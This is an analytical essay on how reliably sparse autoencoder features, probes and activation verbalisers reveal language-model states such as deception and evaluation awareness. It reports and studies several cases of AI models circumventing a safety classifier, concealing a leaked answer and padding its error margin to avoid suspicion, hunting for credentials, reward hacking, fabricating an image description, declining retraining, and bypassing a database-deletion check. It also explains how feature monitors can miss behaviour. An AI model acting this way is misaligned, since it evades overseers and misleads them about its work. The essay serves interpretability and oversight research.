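Features can also be ranked by their effect on the output. The estimate that takes the least compute multiplies a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes directly. Removing the feature and rerunning the rest of the model takes more compute, but it finds influential features that are only weakly active, like the California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, the researcher has to choose which output to measure. It is easy to measure how much a feature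 favors "Sacramento" over "Albany", but harder to measure its effect on deception, because a deceptive reply seldom depends on a single token.

The quick estimate also misses features that work through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Liu and Deng identified features that direct which earlier tokens a token draws on in the next layer. Such a feature need not promote any recognisable word. Removing one changed the relevant attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature did, depending on the model and layer.

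### Labels fitted to the strongest examples

An automatic label usually describes the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, but in a conversation most of the feature's activity is well below its maximum. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested labels on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but they missed more activating passages, and their performance fell faster as activations weakened. Testing only on the strongest passages would not have revealed this.

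*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature, from a small model, that fires when "board" has appeared earlier in a text and is about to appear again. Its high values were very specific to this pattern, but its lower values included many apparent false positives. Some of these were looser cases of the same pattern that the automatic check had missed. Others may have arisen because the SAE's 16,000 or so features were too few for each to have a single meaning.

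If a feature labelled "distress" stays at a tenth of its maximum for ten turns, the label is weak evidence of what the feature is responding to. A researcher should read other passages where the feature is about that active before interpreting the trace.

### Testing a label

A label that is too broad can still pass the standard test of predicting which unseen passages will activate the feature. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored well because every activating passage contains the word and few randomly chosen passages do.

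Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also makes it look more precise than it is. Suppose predictions based on the label are right for 90% of each kind. If only 10 passages in 1,000 activate the feature, the positive predictions will include 9 of those passages and 99 others, so only about 8% of them will be right.

Another test is to write new texts that fit the label and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed completely, both from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. One feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The other was labelled as responding to web development but responded to the programming language Dart. *SAEExplainer* uses these cases to promote its own labelling method, so they don't show how common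 such failures are. *SAGE* (2025) builds the test into the labelling process by having a language model propose several explanations, try them on the feature and revise them. This can also reveal that a feature has several unrelated triggers, which a single description tends to miss. *FADE* (2025) found that labels fitted a larger SAE, with about 65,000 features, no better than one with about 16,000, perhaps because finer concepts are harder to put into words.

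Counterexamples are a harder test because they separate a behaviour from the words that usually accompany it. Ma and colleagues first took the tokens that most activated each supposed reasoning feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the features became significantly more active. That range includes small effects; in the main experiments, 23 to 66% of features showed large ones. The result is a little less surprising given that the inserted tokens were already known to activate the features.

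They then took 248 features that had not responded to the inserted tokens and asked Gemini 3 Pro to refute each one. Gemini proposed what the feature might be detecting and wrote two kinds of text:

- passages without reasoning, which counted against the feature if they brought it above half of its maximum on a set of reasoning samples;
- paraphrases of reasoning passages, which counted against it if its value stayed below 5% of that maximum.

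Gemini had up to ten rounds of testing, and none of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

This standard is strict, because a feature can fail on a few passages written to defeat it and still be right most of the time in ordinary conversations. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many. Still, the test is easy to apply to the features that people want to monitor. A feature labelled "deceiving the user" could be tested on a history of wartime spies, which uses the vocabulary of deception, and on a reply that falsely claims to have run a program, which is deceptive but doesn't use that vocabulary. If the feature fires only on the history, it is tracking the topic of deception rather than the behaviour.

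Liu and Deng compare a feature's vectors with the model's vocabulary, which requires no example texts. They rank the tokens that should activate the feature, or that the feature should promote. They consider a feature's meaning clear if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few of them. When they asked Llama-3-70B to judge features without seeing the results, its judgments agreed well with this rule (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

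The method can expose an ambiguity that a short label hides. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "trusted" but also "distrust" and "mistrust", so we can't tell from a rise in it whether trust is growing or falling. But the test works for words, and on average only about a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's features passed it. A feature for a diffuse concept, such as the model being tested, might well fail the test and still be useful.

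### Whether another SAE would find the same feature

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. If a feature reflects something definite in the language model, we would expect it to appear whatever the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Two SAEs shared only 42% of their features for the small model Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

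A feature can have a good label and still have no close match in another SAE. One Pythia feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and apparently responded to fragments of words.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder vector. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, though most features recurred in nearly every SAE or in almost none. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test ignores the encoder, which makes it easier to pass, and probably also because the SAEs were smaller.

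The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. This difference is mildly encouraging for tracking broad states such as distress, which have little to do with fragments of words.

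Unstable features together occupy much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Suppose the region has four dimensions. One SAE might describe it with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another with (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every similarity between the two sets is ½ or −½, so no feature has a match, but both sets cover the same space. In such a case, the total size of the activation within the region would be more reproducible than the activation of any one feature, and so better to plot.

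The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs of four designs for three language models on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a match in the 500-million-token SAE was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the shares were 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3%.

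Reconstructions from the SAEs trained on little data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, and their label scores showed no consistent trend. An SAE can therefore pass the standard benchmarks even though more training would replace most of its features. In one pair of features with middling similarity, the label for the feature from the SAE trained on little data was about cancer and medical research, while the other feature's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

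These figures may even be too high for independently trained SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both had started training from the same random weights.

### Changing the model

Researchers train many SAEs on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and then apply them to a chat model further trained from it. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat models' activations reasonably well, leaving about 7 to 8% more variance unexplained than for the base models. But on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the base and chat models often activated different features. The number of features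 active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.1 to 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues looked for refusal features in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. In each model, they chose the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five appeared on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the direction from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the direction from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%.

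The two lists are not perfectly comparable because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break, so some of the difference may come from the format. Even so, a feature that was largely inactive on harmful requests in the base model can become part of refusal in the chat model, and a label written from the base model's activations would not describe that role. It is safer to choose and label features on the chat model itself, in the format it will use.

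Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, can also change feature readings. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran original and quantised models on the same tokens through an unchanged SAE, and counted a feature as surviving if its values in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. The perplexity in the title is a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

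| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than before, although nearly a fifth of its features had fallen below the threshold. Features with low peak values were the most likely to fall below it. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak value stayed above the threshold, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

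The table may not apply directly to deployed models, because Duan tested only two small models and used simple rounding, which does more damage than the careful methods common in practice. Gemma's perplexity was very high even before quantisation, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a fairer one, so the set-up may not have run the model normally. The Gemma figures also cover only the 7,144 features, out of 16,384, that fired on more than one token in 1,000, so they could easily leave out a feature for something as rare as deception.

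### Evaluation awareness in Gemma 3

In a small study, *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3 27B via steering*, Murdych (2026) searched the SAEs Google had released for Gemma 3 27B for features of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

Murdych chose features by comparing pairs of phrases with similar wording, only one of which expressed the concept. For murder, an example pair is "I unplugged his life support" and "I unplugged his console". A feature passed if it was active at the last token of the first phrase, where the meaning becomes clear, and not active in the second. Each concept had ten pairs in ten languages, and Murdych kept the features that passed on all of them.

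Requiring a feature to pass on all ten pairs guards well against features for particular words and against luck. If an irrelevant feature had a 30% chance of passing on each pair, independently, its chance of passing all ten would be about 6 in a million. The requirement also rejects useful features, since one that responds correctly 80% of the time would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Using more languages doesn't help if the phrases about testing also sound more artificial or more dramatic in every language.

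Murdych then measured the chosen features in four scenarios, each an attempt to get Gemma to misbehave, and added up their values. The features were least active in the most realistic scenario. This result is more credible because Murdych ranked the scenarios by realism before looking at the features, and because all four had the same number of tokens, so length could not affect the sums. Murdych concludes that the features seem to be a reliable indicator of how contrived a scenario is. Steering against them reportedly made Gemma's behaviour more honest without garbling its replies.

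Four scenarios are too few to show reliability, because two rankings of four items will match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The realism ranking was one person's judgement, and all the results come from a single model. Murdych does not report trying the features on an obviously fictional story that is not a test, or on a test that looks like ordinary work, so the features might be detecting fiction, melodrama or attempts at manipulation.

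Work on other models suggests this is a real danger. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) took four contrasts that Anthropic had used on its Claude models and tried them on the open model Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fictional and real situations carried over, and the resulting direction mixed awareness of being tested with harmfulness. That study steered with directions in activation space rather than SAE features, but Murdych's scenarios were all attempts to draw out misbehaviour, so they could cause the same confusion.

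"Evaluation awareness" may also be too broad a label for a single trace. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning when it suspected a test. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the request as a test of its abilities than when it took it as a test of what it would refuse. If a sum like Murdych's includes features for both suspicions, the same rise could come before a refusal in one conversation and compliance in another.

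## What an active feature does and does not tell you

A researcher may have good reason to trust a feature's "deception" label and still misread the feature when it fires in a conversation. The label identifies a concept, but not who is deceiving whom or whether anyone is. The feature may be responding to the topic of the text, another speaker's deception, something the model is doing, a judgement that the model's action is wrong, or words the model is about to write.

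### Five reasons for one feature to fire

In a hypothetical conversation, the owner of an online shop asks an AI assistant how dishonest sellers fake customer reviews, and the assistant explains. She mentions that she hid last month's losses from her business partner, then asks the assistant to run tests on her checkout page. The test program crashes, but the assistant replies that every test passed. When she asks whether it is sure, it admits that it never saw a result and that its answer misled her.

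A "deception" feature could fire at five points in this conversation, each time for a different reason.

| Where the feature fires | Possible cause | A comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation of fake reviews | The topic | Put the same explanation in an encyclopaedia article, where nobody is deceiving a reader |
| The owner's remark about her losses | Another speaker's deception | Have her say that she told her partner about the losses |
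| The last token before the false reply | Preparation of the next output | Compare similar conversations that lead to false and to honest replies |
| "Every test passed" | The model's own action | Keep the words, but let the tests succeed |
| The admission | A judgement about the action | Have the assistant admit to a bluff in a game, where deceiving is allowed |

Most of these comparisons need a second one to rule out other explanations. If the feature fires on a false "every test passed" and not on a true one, the wording can't explain the difference. But the false version also follows a crash, so a feature for program errors would give the same result. A third version, in which the program crashes and the assistant says so, would test for this. To check whether the feature responds only to the model's own falsehood, the researcher could paste in the same false report as a message from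 a colleague.

To test whether a feature reflects preparation for a false reply, we have to compare different conversations, some of which usually lead to false replies and some of which rarely do. If we instead sample 20 replies to the owner's request and half are false, the reading just before the reply is the same in all 20, because it depends only on the earlier text. In Claude Mythos Preview, the reading can be taken at the punctuation mark that opens the model's turn, where the model often stores information about its coming reply, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

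The causes can also overlap. The assistant's false reply comes soon after the owner's story about her losses, and some of the feature's activity may be left over from that story. Replaying the conversation without the story would show how much.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the SAE features that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. In layer 16, the selected features were active almost only under truthful instructions. In layer 32 the pattern reversed, and the selected features fired strongly under deceptive instructions. The paper interprets this as middle layers suppressing a cue for the truth and later layers amplifying the deceptive output. That may be right, but the prompts themselves differ, so a feature that responded to being told to lie would separate them equally well. A prompt that quotes the deceptive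 instruction and then cancels it would help distinguish these explanations.

Even when a topic makes a feature fire, the topic can be hard to recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a method that selects features, without looking at their labels, to defend a model against jailbreaks. The third-ranked feature seemed to fire on musicians and stories about them, which made it an odd choice. But many of the passages also mentioned danger, harm or other sensitive matters. Someone tracking this feature through a chat might dismiss a high reading as talk about music. The second-ranked feature had no discernible pattern.

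### How Anthropic monitored training transcripts

In February 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features among the methods it was trying out in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, it used them to monitor Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Anthropic had not done this on such a scale before.

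Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through an unfinished version of the model. An automated pipeline built contrasting examples for a list of concepts and found features that corresponded to them. The list included deception, distress, evaluation awareness, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well on a task. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. The monitoring then worked as follows:

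1. Anthropic periodically took a sample of transcripts from training and recorded each feature's maximum value in each transcript.
2. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile, judged against a separate calibration set.
3. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature had fired for "uninteresting reasons". Examples are a model that is only reading about the concept, or one that is writing fiction in which a character invokes it.
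4. The pipeline filtered the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour, and people read the worst of them.

The threshold is relative, so each feature will flag about one in a hundred transcripts like those in the calibration set, even if the behaviour never occurs. Using the maximum also gives long transcripts more chances to exceed the threshold. Neither matters much if the aim is to find transcripts worth reading, but a flag is not evidence of misbehaviour until someone has checked what happened.

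The third step removes many cases where the cause is the topic or a fictional speaker. It doesn't separate an action from a judgement about the action, and it relies on one Claude model to decide why a feature fired in another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later assessment, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under assessment, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies here, since the sorting could discard transcripts that contain a certain kind of shortcut if Claude models tend to classify it as normal engineering.

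Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used the feature values themselves as a training signal. Doing so could make later readings less trustworthy, because a model trained to keep a "deception" feature low might learn to represent deception in some other way and go on deceiving.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched through files for the criteria used to score its task and eventually found them. Anyone reading the transcript could see the search. The feature was useful for picking this transcript out of a large number, which doesn't require its label to be exactly right.

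Another transcript shows how much harder it is to infer the model's view of its own action. The task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered this plan. Anthropic takes the feature to mean that the model represented the plan as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding such an episode could teach a model to ignore restrictions. But nobody had forbidden the model to empty files, and the missing tool was an accident. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the feature activated on terms like "dishonest". If the model had used such a word in its reasoning, the feature may have responded to the word, and the reading would reveal little that the transcript doesn't already show. Anthropic could test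 whether the feature reflects a moral judgement by telling the model in advance that emptying the files is acceptable and seeing whether the feature still fires.

### A way around a blocked permission

Two further episodes come from Anthropic's internal use of early versions of Mythos Preview as a coding assistant. In one, a safety classifier that screens the model's actions stopped the model from putting a risky permission setting into a script. A "policy violation" feature fired when the model first tried to include the setting, and again when it conceded that the block was appropriate.

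The model then planned to get around the block by omitting the setting but leaving a place for it, with a comment telling the user to add it when starting the script. As the model wrote this comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked the second version too, and the model then stopped and wrote a clean script.

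The comment's topic alone can't explain these readings. However, the model had just been discussing why the classifier objected, and that discussion could have kept a policy-violation feature active. This explains the secrecy features less well, because they seem to respond to what the model was doing.

"Secrecy" is still a misleading word for it. The comment openly told the user what to add, so at most the model was hiding the setting from the classifier. Someone who saw the secrecy features on a trace without reading the script might well conclude that the model was deceiving the user.

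Anthropic concludes more narrowly that the features track the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. It bases this on an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. At the first block, the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate and the decision to leave the setting to the user as "the right call".

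This reading of the evidence is sensible, and more cautious than the one the labels suggest. The claim about what the model thought is the weaker half because it depends on the verbaliser. Anthropic warns that verbalisers can invent details, though it considers a concept that recurs at several tokens solid evidence. The verbaliser and the SAE also read the same model's activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be.

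A more direct test would be to replay the episode with an added message in which someone with authority approves the setting. If the secrecy and policy-violation features still fired on the comment, they would be responding to the technique. If their activation fell, they would depend on whether the model had permission. In a second replay, another programmer could write the comment, with the model only reading it.

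### A leaked answer

In the other episode, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model didn't tell anyone and submitted the leaked number. It also widened the margin of error around the number, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

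| Point in the episode | Features that fired |
|---|---|
| The search that was too broad | None of concern |
| The answer appears | Cheating, having privileged information, "point of no return" |
| The model reasons that the leak was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| The model chooses the margin of error | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The order of events is good evidence against some mundane explanations. A feature that responded to databases, or to the instruction not to read the records, should also have been active during the search. Anthropic also infers that the search was an accident, because no worrying features were active during it. The transcript fits this, although a feature can be inactive for many reasons.

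Some readings add more than others to what the transcript already shows. When the model chose the margin of error, it reasoned openly about how its answer would look. The active features for suspicion and manipulation match what it wrote, but a careful reader would have caught the problem without them. The reading from when the answer appeared is more informative, because it suggests that the model represented the leak as an unfair advantage before it decided what to write.

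The reading on the model's excuse is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic takes the rationalisation features to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as somewhat disingenuous. Yet Anthropic also says the search was unintentional, so the features fired on a statement that was at least partly true. Both can be true, because someone can see an answer by accident and then use the accident as an excuse for keeping quiet. But the features might also fire on any statement of the form "I didn't mean to", sincere or not. Anthropic could test this by checking whether they fire when the model says the same thing while reporting the leak to its user.

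### How strong this evidence is

In both episodes, the features fired when events in the transcript could explain them. Cheating features, for example, appeared just after a leak, which we would not expect if the labels were meaningless. This is some evidence that the features carry information about what the model is doing.

The two episodes provide much less evidence about how reliable the features are. Anthropic presents a few of many flagged transcripts, and it selected the leaked-answer episode because the model had behaved badly in it. The episodes don't show how often the same features fire during honest work. A coding assistant that notices leaked data and reports it might activate the "cheating" feature just as strongly.

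Choosing features after reading the transcript is also a problem. Deception was on Anthropic's list of concepts from the start, but someone seems to have noticed the "just following orders" feature in the transcript afterwards. An investigator who knows that a model has cheated, and can look through every active feature, will probably find some labels that fit. If 100 features are active at each token and one label in 200 sounds sinister, about 39% of tokens would have at least one such label by chance, assuming the features fire independently.

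Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic has not published the SAE or the model. The published figures show the strongest examples for the features in each episode and the words those features promote, so readers can check whether a label is plausible, but they can't test a feature on new text. Anthropic built the model, trained the SAE, selected the episodes and interpreted the results. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, repeats the findings about concealment and manipulation and relates the system card to the institute's framework for monitoring loss of control, but it does not independently check the findings.

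Anthropic studied several early versions of Mythos Preview but describes training the SAE on one snapshot, so its labels could fit the other versions badly. Galichin and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models suggests this risk, although the snapshots may differ from each other less than base and chat models do. Anthropic also warns that the behaviour in its examples may not represent the final model, in which it did not observe the cover-up of the leaked answer.

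In its summary, Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview breaks rules, active features often indicate some awareness that the action is unsafe or forbidden. It is more careful about claiming awareness when it discusses individual cases. In one, a user asked the model to submit some code, but the model lacked the necessary credentials and searched for them in places it was not supposed to look. A feature for security risks became active at the first such attempt and grew stronger as the search went on. Anthropic concludes that the model represented the action as possibly unsafe, but finds no clear evidence that the model knew it was wrong.

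That distinction matters because a competent programmer recognizes the risk in a piece of code whether or not the code is allowed. We would also want the feature to fire when a model is repairing a security flaw. The card's steering experiments suggest that the features for such actions may combine the action's content with a negative connotation, so the model may not clearly separate representing an action from judging it.

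### Awareness in later Claude models

By June 2026, SAE features were no longer at the centre of Anthropic's monitoring, as they had been in April. Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns in Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a single model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for the two versions reports that these probes ran on every training transcript for most of post-training, whereas the earlier monitoring had used samples. A Claude-based investigator then examined the worst transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, a system that includes an activation verbaliser.

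These tools produce sentences or scores instead of labelled features, but they still leave open what caused a reading. Anthropic cautions that the verbaliser's descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. On their own, the descriptions indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The card's summary nevertheless states that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it engages in them. The detailed findings limit this claim to "some cases", but that is all that selected examples can support.

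In one of the better examples, a placeholder had replaced an image, so Mythos 5 could not see it. The model still described the image in detail and gave no sign that anything was missing. The verbaliser's descriptions of the same tokens repeatedly mentioned fabrication. The model's reply didn't refer to making anything up, so its wording probably didn't cause those mentions. An obvious control would be to supply a real image that matches the description and check whether the references to fabrication disappear.

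In another example, the topic is a much more likely cause. During a simulated conversation about the model's autonomy, an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining. It declined, but promised not to sabotage anything or deceive the evaluators. The verbaliser's output for the same passage included "weighing sabotage" and described the company as an adversary. But the model's reply contained the word "sabotage", and the whole conversation was about resisting retraining. Anthropic also notes that the verbaliser may pick up such associations even if the model has not adopted them.

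An emotion probe's label can lead readers to attribute the emotion to the wrong speaker. A "feeling anxious" probe flagged a conversation in which a furious writer swore at the model over drafting errors. In its visible reasoning, the model treated the complaints as fair, while the verbaliser mostly described the user, calling them manipulative and abusive. The probe's name suggests an emotion in the model, and there may have been one, but the user's anger alone might have been enough to raise the score.

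A "feeling bored" probe led reviewers to a coding agent that had found a finished solution to its task in the project's history, used it, and presented a clean result without mentioning the source. No rule prohibited looking there, but Anthropic counts the episode as reward hacking. The probe helped reviewers find the behavior, but its label would have been a poor explanation of what the model was doing.

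The findings for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, further complicate the claim about awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes applying a natural language autoencoder to transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot, that other monitoring had already flagged. The Claude-based investigator was instructed to look for internal representations that contradicted the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. The findings therefore don't show how common such differences are in ordinary use.

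In some recurring cases, the model carried out an action while representing it as destructive or beyond what the user had asked for. In others, it seemed to represent a permission that nobody had given. In the published example, a policy check stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered working around the check or handing the task back to the user, then chose the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the verbaliser's output suggested that the user had already approved.

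If that reading is correct, the model was acting on a false belief about its instructions, which is a different fault from knowingly breaking a rule and probably needs a different remedy. But the verbaliser may have invented the approval. The user's approval was also an obvious topic at that moment, since the model had just been weighing whether to hand the decision back. To test this, Anthropic could replay the transcript twice, once with a message granting approval and once with a message refusing it. If the verbaliser still reported approval after a clear refusal, its description would be weak evidence of what the model believed.

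## What an inactive feature does and does not tell you

A "deception" feature can read zero throughout a conversation for at least six reasons, and the absence of deception is only one of them. A zero reading is therefore not enough to conclude that the model was honest.

| Why the feature reads zero | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model does not represent the concept | Add a clear instance of the concept to the conversation and see whether the feature fires |
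| A layer of the model has pushed the direction down | Compute the feature's raw score before and after that layer, then remove the layer's update |
| The score fell below the cutoff | Record the raw score and the cutoff along with the reading |
| A more specific feature took over | Look for an active feature whose decoder vector points partly the same way, and remove it |
| The concept is spread over many features | Train a probe on all the feature values together |
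| The dictionary has no feature for the concept | Train a probe on the original activations and another on the reconstruction error |

Adding a clear instance of deception to the conversation shows whether a deception feature can fire in that kind of conversation. If the feature still reads zero when the assistant writes "I lied to you about the test results", its earlier zeros are very little evidence that the assistant wasn't being deceptive. If it fires, those zeros are somewhat better evidence, at least against deception that is equally blatant. A zero can also be correct when a reply is false. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date isn't deceiving anyone, so a good deception feature should stay inactive.

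A feature can also be inactive because a layer has subtracted its direction from the residual stream. Suppose a feature has an encoder bias of −0.6. In one conversation, nothing in the activation points along its encoder row, so its raw score is −0.6. In another, the early layers contribute 2.0 along the row, which raises the score to 1.4, and a later layer then contributes −2.0, which returns it to −0.6. The feature reads zero in both conversations. We can tell them apart by applying the encoder row to the residual stream before the later layer, where the scores are −0.6 and 1.4. This check is rough, because the same direction may mean something else earlier in the model. A better check is to delete the later layer's update and see whether the feature comes back. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* proposes that middle layers suppress a cue for the truth, and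 either check could test this.

### A cutoff that moves

In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop to zero because other features have become stronger. For example, an SAE with k = 4 keeps only the four strongest features at each token. Suppose we read its "distress" feature at one token in turn 1 and another in turn 6, and by turn 6 the user has pasted in a spreadsheet, which activates features for tables and numbers. If four of those features are stronger than the distress feature at the second token, the distress feature will read zero there, even if its value before the TopK step is the same as in turn 1.

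| | Turn 1 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest raw scores | 5.2, 3.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2 | 5.2, 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.9 |
| Cutoff (the fourth highest) | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Raw score for "distress" | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Reading for "distress" | 1.9 | 0 |

The spreadsheet has raised the cutoff for counting a feature as active, so the distress seems to vanish from the trace even though the activation's component along the feature's encoder row is as large as before.

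BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this problem because their thresholds are fixed after training. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. In both types, a score that fluctuates around the threshold will still make the trace jump between zero and a positive value.

The size of the problem depends on how many features are close to the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by having GPT-4o reword short passages, checking by hand that the meaning was the same, and running both versions through GPT-2 small and a TopK SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128. Features that were active at least half the time stayed active after the rewording in about 96% of cases. Rare features, defined in the paper as those active 0.5 to 5% of the time, stayed active in 58.5% of cases in a set of 148 pairs and 46.7% in a larger set of 1,712.

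They also measured each feature's margin, which is its score minus the cutoff (0.1 for "distress" in turn 1). They sorted about 38,000 activations into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The margin looks less useful on a second measure. When an activation that disappeared was paired with one that survived, the one that disappeared had the smaller margin 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, the margin takes almost no effort to record, and a zero that follows a reading with a tiny margin deserves little weight.

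Rewording the text can make a feature inactive in two ways. Other features may outrank it, as in our example, or its own score may fall to zero or below, so that ReLU removes it even if it is still in the top k. With k = 128, the lowest selected scores in GPT-2 were often negative, so both occurred, and the raw scores are needed to tell which one removed a given feature.

Huang and colleagues found that the survival of rare features depends more on k than on the size of the dictionary. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered their survival rate from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while quadrupling the number of features hardly changed it. The larger k also improved reconstruction, so someone who picks an SAE for its low reconstruction error may get one whose rare features survive less often. Part of this effect probably arises because a larger k admits weaker activations, which are easier to lose.

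These percentages may not carry over to a chat model. The test used activations averaged over each passage, which ordinary SAEs reconstruct poorly. The results also vary widely between models. In the small chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 93% of rare activations survived even in the larger SAE, compared with about 65% in Gemma-2-9B.

The averages also leave out nearly three quarters of the SAE's live features, which were active less than 0.5% of the time. Any feature for deception would probably be among them.

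Adding a training term that keeps a feature ranked above its nearest competitors in the paraphrase raised survival in the larger set from 46.7% to 55.5%, but it did not help on Gemma.

### Features that miss what they should catch

A feature can also fail to activate on a whole class of texts that fit its apparent meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini never saw a label for the feature, so a bad label can't explain why a new passage fails to activate it.

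Most features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million features did well. But some failed often, even among features that would normally be considered well understood. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

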